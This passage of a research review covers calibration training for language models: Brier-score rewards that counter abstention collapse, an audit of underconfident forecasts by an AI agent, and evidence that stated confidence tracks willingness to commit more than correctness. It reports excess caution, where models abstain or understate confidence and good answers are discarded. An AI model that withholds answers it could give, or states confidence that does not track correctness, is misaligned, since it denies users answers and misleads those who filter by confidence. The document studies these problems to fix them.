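The calibration error of 0.21 on new subjects is large enough to make a confidence threshold misleading. Damani and colleagues found that the model still tended towards overconfidence rather than excess caution, so a user who demanded 80% certainty could receive answers that were right much less than 80% of the time.

Training for accuracy and confidence together may also create conflicts. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a later method, DCPO, that trains the reasoning text and the confidence statement separately, because the two goals can pull the model's parameters in opposite directions. In Damani and colleagues' experiments with maths problems, the combined reward lowered calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 and left accuracy almost unchanged (72.7% against 72.9%), so any conflict was mild.

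### The remedy for abstention collapse

Che and colleagues tested the remedy on the same mixture of hard and easy questions that had made their models stop answering, but forced every reply to begin with the word that signals an answer. The reward was 1 minus the Brier score, plus 2 points for a correct answer. They counted a question as answered if the model's confidence was above 82%, the threshold that corresponds to a 4.5-point penalty for a wrong answer.

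In three runs with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, coverage of the easy questions rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81. Accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and the Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. In a single run with the 7-billion-parameter model, coverage rose from 0.42 to 0.98, final accuracy was 0.94, and the final Brier score was 0.05.

Unlike the push to answer in the earlier design, the push on the reported confidence doesn't fade. Its size is 2(p − c), so a question with a 90% chance of success and a reported confidence of 1% produces a push of 1.78. Every response now contains an answer to grade, so the model keeps practising even on questions where its confidence is low.

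A simulation shows that this steady push is what matters. When Che and colleagues gave every confidence below the threshold the same score, the push disappeared in that range, and the model's confidence drifted to 0.7499 and stayed there, just below the threshold of 0.750. In a case where the learner that could abstain answered nothing, the learner trained with the full Brier score earned 97% of the best possible score.

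The smaller model still shows some excess caution. It was right on more than 90% of the easy questions, yet an 82% threshold would discard about a fifth of its answers to them. Che and colleagues attribute this to how they measured confidence. They trained a linear probe rather than asking the model for a number. The probe is a simple formula that computes a probability from the model's internal state after it reads the question. The larger model's probe started with similar coverage but ended close to the ideal.

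Part of the rise in accuracy may come from models learning the answers to questions they saw repeatedly in training, which would not help with new questions. The remedy is also untested for confidence that a model states in words. The model then chooses among possible numbers much as it chose between answering and abstaining, so training can again have little effect on the probability of a number that the model almost never writes. Che and colleagues expect this to do little harm in practice because language models usually start out overconfident.

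### Whether caution moves into the number

Letting the user set the threshold does not help if the model understates its confidence. If a model is right 90% of the time but states 70% confidence, a user with an 82% threshold discards all of its answers. Forecasting is a natural place to look for understated confidence, because forecasts are probabilities that can later be scored against outcomes.

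FutureSearch's *Some rare examples of AIs being underconfident* describes an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6 that had to forecast whether more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent found that 1.1 million people had voted in the primary and that general elections had historically drawn 1.22 times as many voters, which implied a turnout of 1.34 million. But it called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and forecast only a 25% chance of turnout above 1.3 million. More than 2 million people ended up voting.

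The estimate was only 3% above the line, so doubt about the ratio justified a forecast near 50%, but the agent went down to 25%, a fairly confident prediction that turnout would fall short. Two other forecasts were also lower than doubt alone could justify. The agent gave an 8% chance that the UN Security Council would adopt a ceasefire resolution without a US veto, and a 10% chance that the United States or Venezuela would confirm direct talks, although in both cases it had identified the route by which the event then happened. In these forecasts, the agent leaned towards predicting no change rather than hedging towards 50%.

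The examples come from an audit of 130 of the agent's worst forecasts on BTF-2, a set of 1,417 questions that Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*. Even a well-calibrated agent's worst forecasts will always include events that it called unlikely but that happened, because a quarter of the events it rates at 25% should happen. One of the post's examples shows overconfidence instead. The agent gave an 85% chance that Argentina's peso would fall by at least 8%, but the peso fell by about 5%.

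Evidence about average forecasts is mixed:

- *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that language models hedge towards 50%, for instance by forecasting 60% for an event with a true chance of 85%. Its developers correct this with Platt scaling, a formula fitted to past results that can push probabilities further from the middle.
- *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) finds most models' forecasts more conservative than market prices. The comparison covers only outcomes that came true, for which a higher number always looks better, so it can't show that the models' forecasts were too low overall.
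- *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) finds its model overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a source of economic data.

None of this shows that training rewards cause underconfidence. FutureSearch calls it plausible that human feedback taught models not to sound too sure, and the AIA developers call it likely, but neither tested the idea. A direct test would compare the same model's forecasts before and after training on human feedback.

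Experiments on rewards for forecasts suggest the opposite. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on about 7,000 questions about news events. The model only had to give the probability of a stated event, so it couldn't raise its score by choosing a worse answer, and no bonus was needed. Training with the Brier score cut calibration error from 0.110 to 0.057, and training with the log score cut it to 0.043. The trained models also gave low probabilities more often. Only 28.5% of the events in the test set happened, so some tendency towards "no" is accurate and shouldn't count as excess caution.

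Turtel and colleagues also tried a proper scoring rule that concentrates on errors near 50%. It left the calibration error at 0.095, little better than before training, although all of these rules reward honesty equally in theory. Most of the comparisons used one run per rule.

A forecaster could still abstain by giving no usable number. Turtel and colleagues discouraged this by scoring an unreadable forecast as −1 under the Brier rule, the same as the worst possible forecast. A forecast of 50% scores −0.25 whatever happens, so even a forecaster with no information does better by giving that number than by abstaining. In the final test, no trained model left more than 0.27% of its forecasts unreadable. Live contests can allow abstention on a larger scale. According to *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026), the FutureX contest ranks any agent that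 took part in at least three of the latest eight weeks, so an agent can skip five of those weeks and still be ranked.

### What stated confidence measures

Using a threshold also assumes that stated confidence is mainly an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) tested this with eight models. Each model answered a question and stated its confidence, without being told what would follow. It then saw its answer again and chose either to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or to reply "I don't know".

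Kumaran measured how often a right answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one, and how often an answer the model later committed to had higher stated confidence than one it withdrew. The second figure was 16 percentage points higher on average. Stated confidence predicted whether the model would commit to an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right, though it still distinguished right from wrong answers better than chance.

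That gap could arise even if stated confidence is an honest but imprecise estimate of being right. If a model withdraws every answer below some level of confidence, its confidence predicts its decisions perfectly. To rule out this explanation, Kumaran used the probabilities that models assign internally to the options of a multiple-choice question, which predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran subtracted the part of stated confidence that these probabilities could account for. The remainder still ranked committed answers above withdrawn ones 64% of the time in the median case, but it ranked right answers above wrong ones only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

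The argument is weaker for models that reason at length before answering. Such a model has usually settled on an option before it gives its answer, so the option probabilities reveal little about its uncertainty. In four of seven comparisons, stated confidence predicted correctness better than the option probabilities did. The 16-point gap was about as large in these models, but subtracting the option probabilities gives less clear evidence of its cause.

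Kumaran also examined the internal state of Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, just after it answered and before it was told that it could withdraw answers. A simple classifier using that state ranked answers the model later kept above those it later withdrew 94% of the time. The same method ranked right answers above wrong ones only 66% of the time. Shifting the internal state in a direction associated with low stated confidence made the model withdraw more answers, so the link between the internal state and withdrawal is at least partly causal.

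These results are consistent with the earlier finding that models often ignore their stated confidence when the penalty for a wrong answer determines the threshold for answering. A model can give the answers it is most confident in and still set that threshold too high or too low.

A model's stated confidence partly reflects its readiness to commit to an answer. If training has made the model too reluctant to commit, its stated confidence may be somewhat lower as a result, causing a user who filters answers by confidence to discard good ones. Kumaran suggests that current training may reward signals that control caution without tying them closely to correctness, but the experiments don't test whether this is the cause.

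Training with a Brier term ties stated confidence directly to correctness, but none of Kumaran's models was trained with Damani and colleagues' version of it. Running the two-stage test on a model before and after that training would show whether the gap shrinks. If it doesn't, using a probe to read confidence from the model's internal state, as Che and colleagues did, may be safer than asking the model for a number, provided the developer trains the probe on whether answers were right and not on whether the model stood by them.
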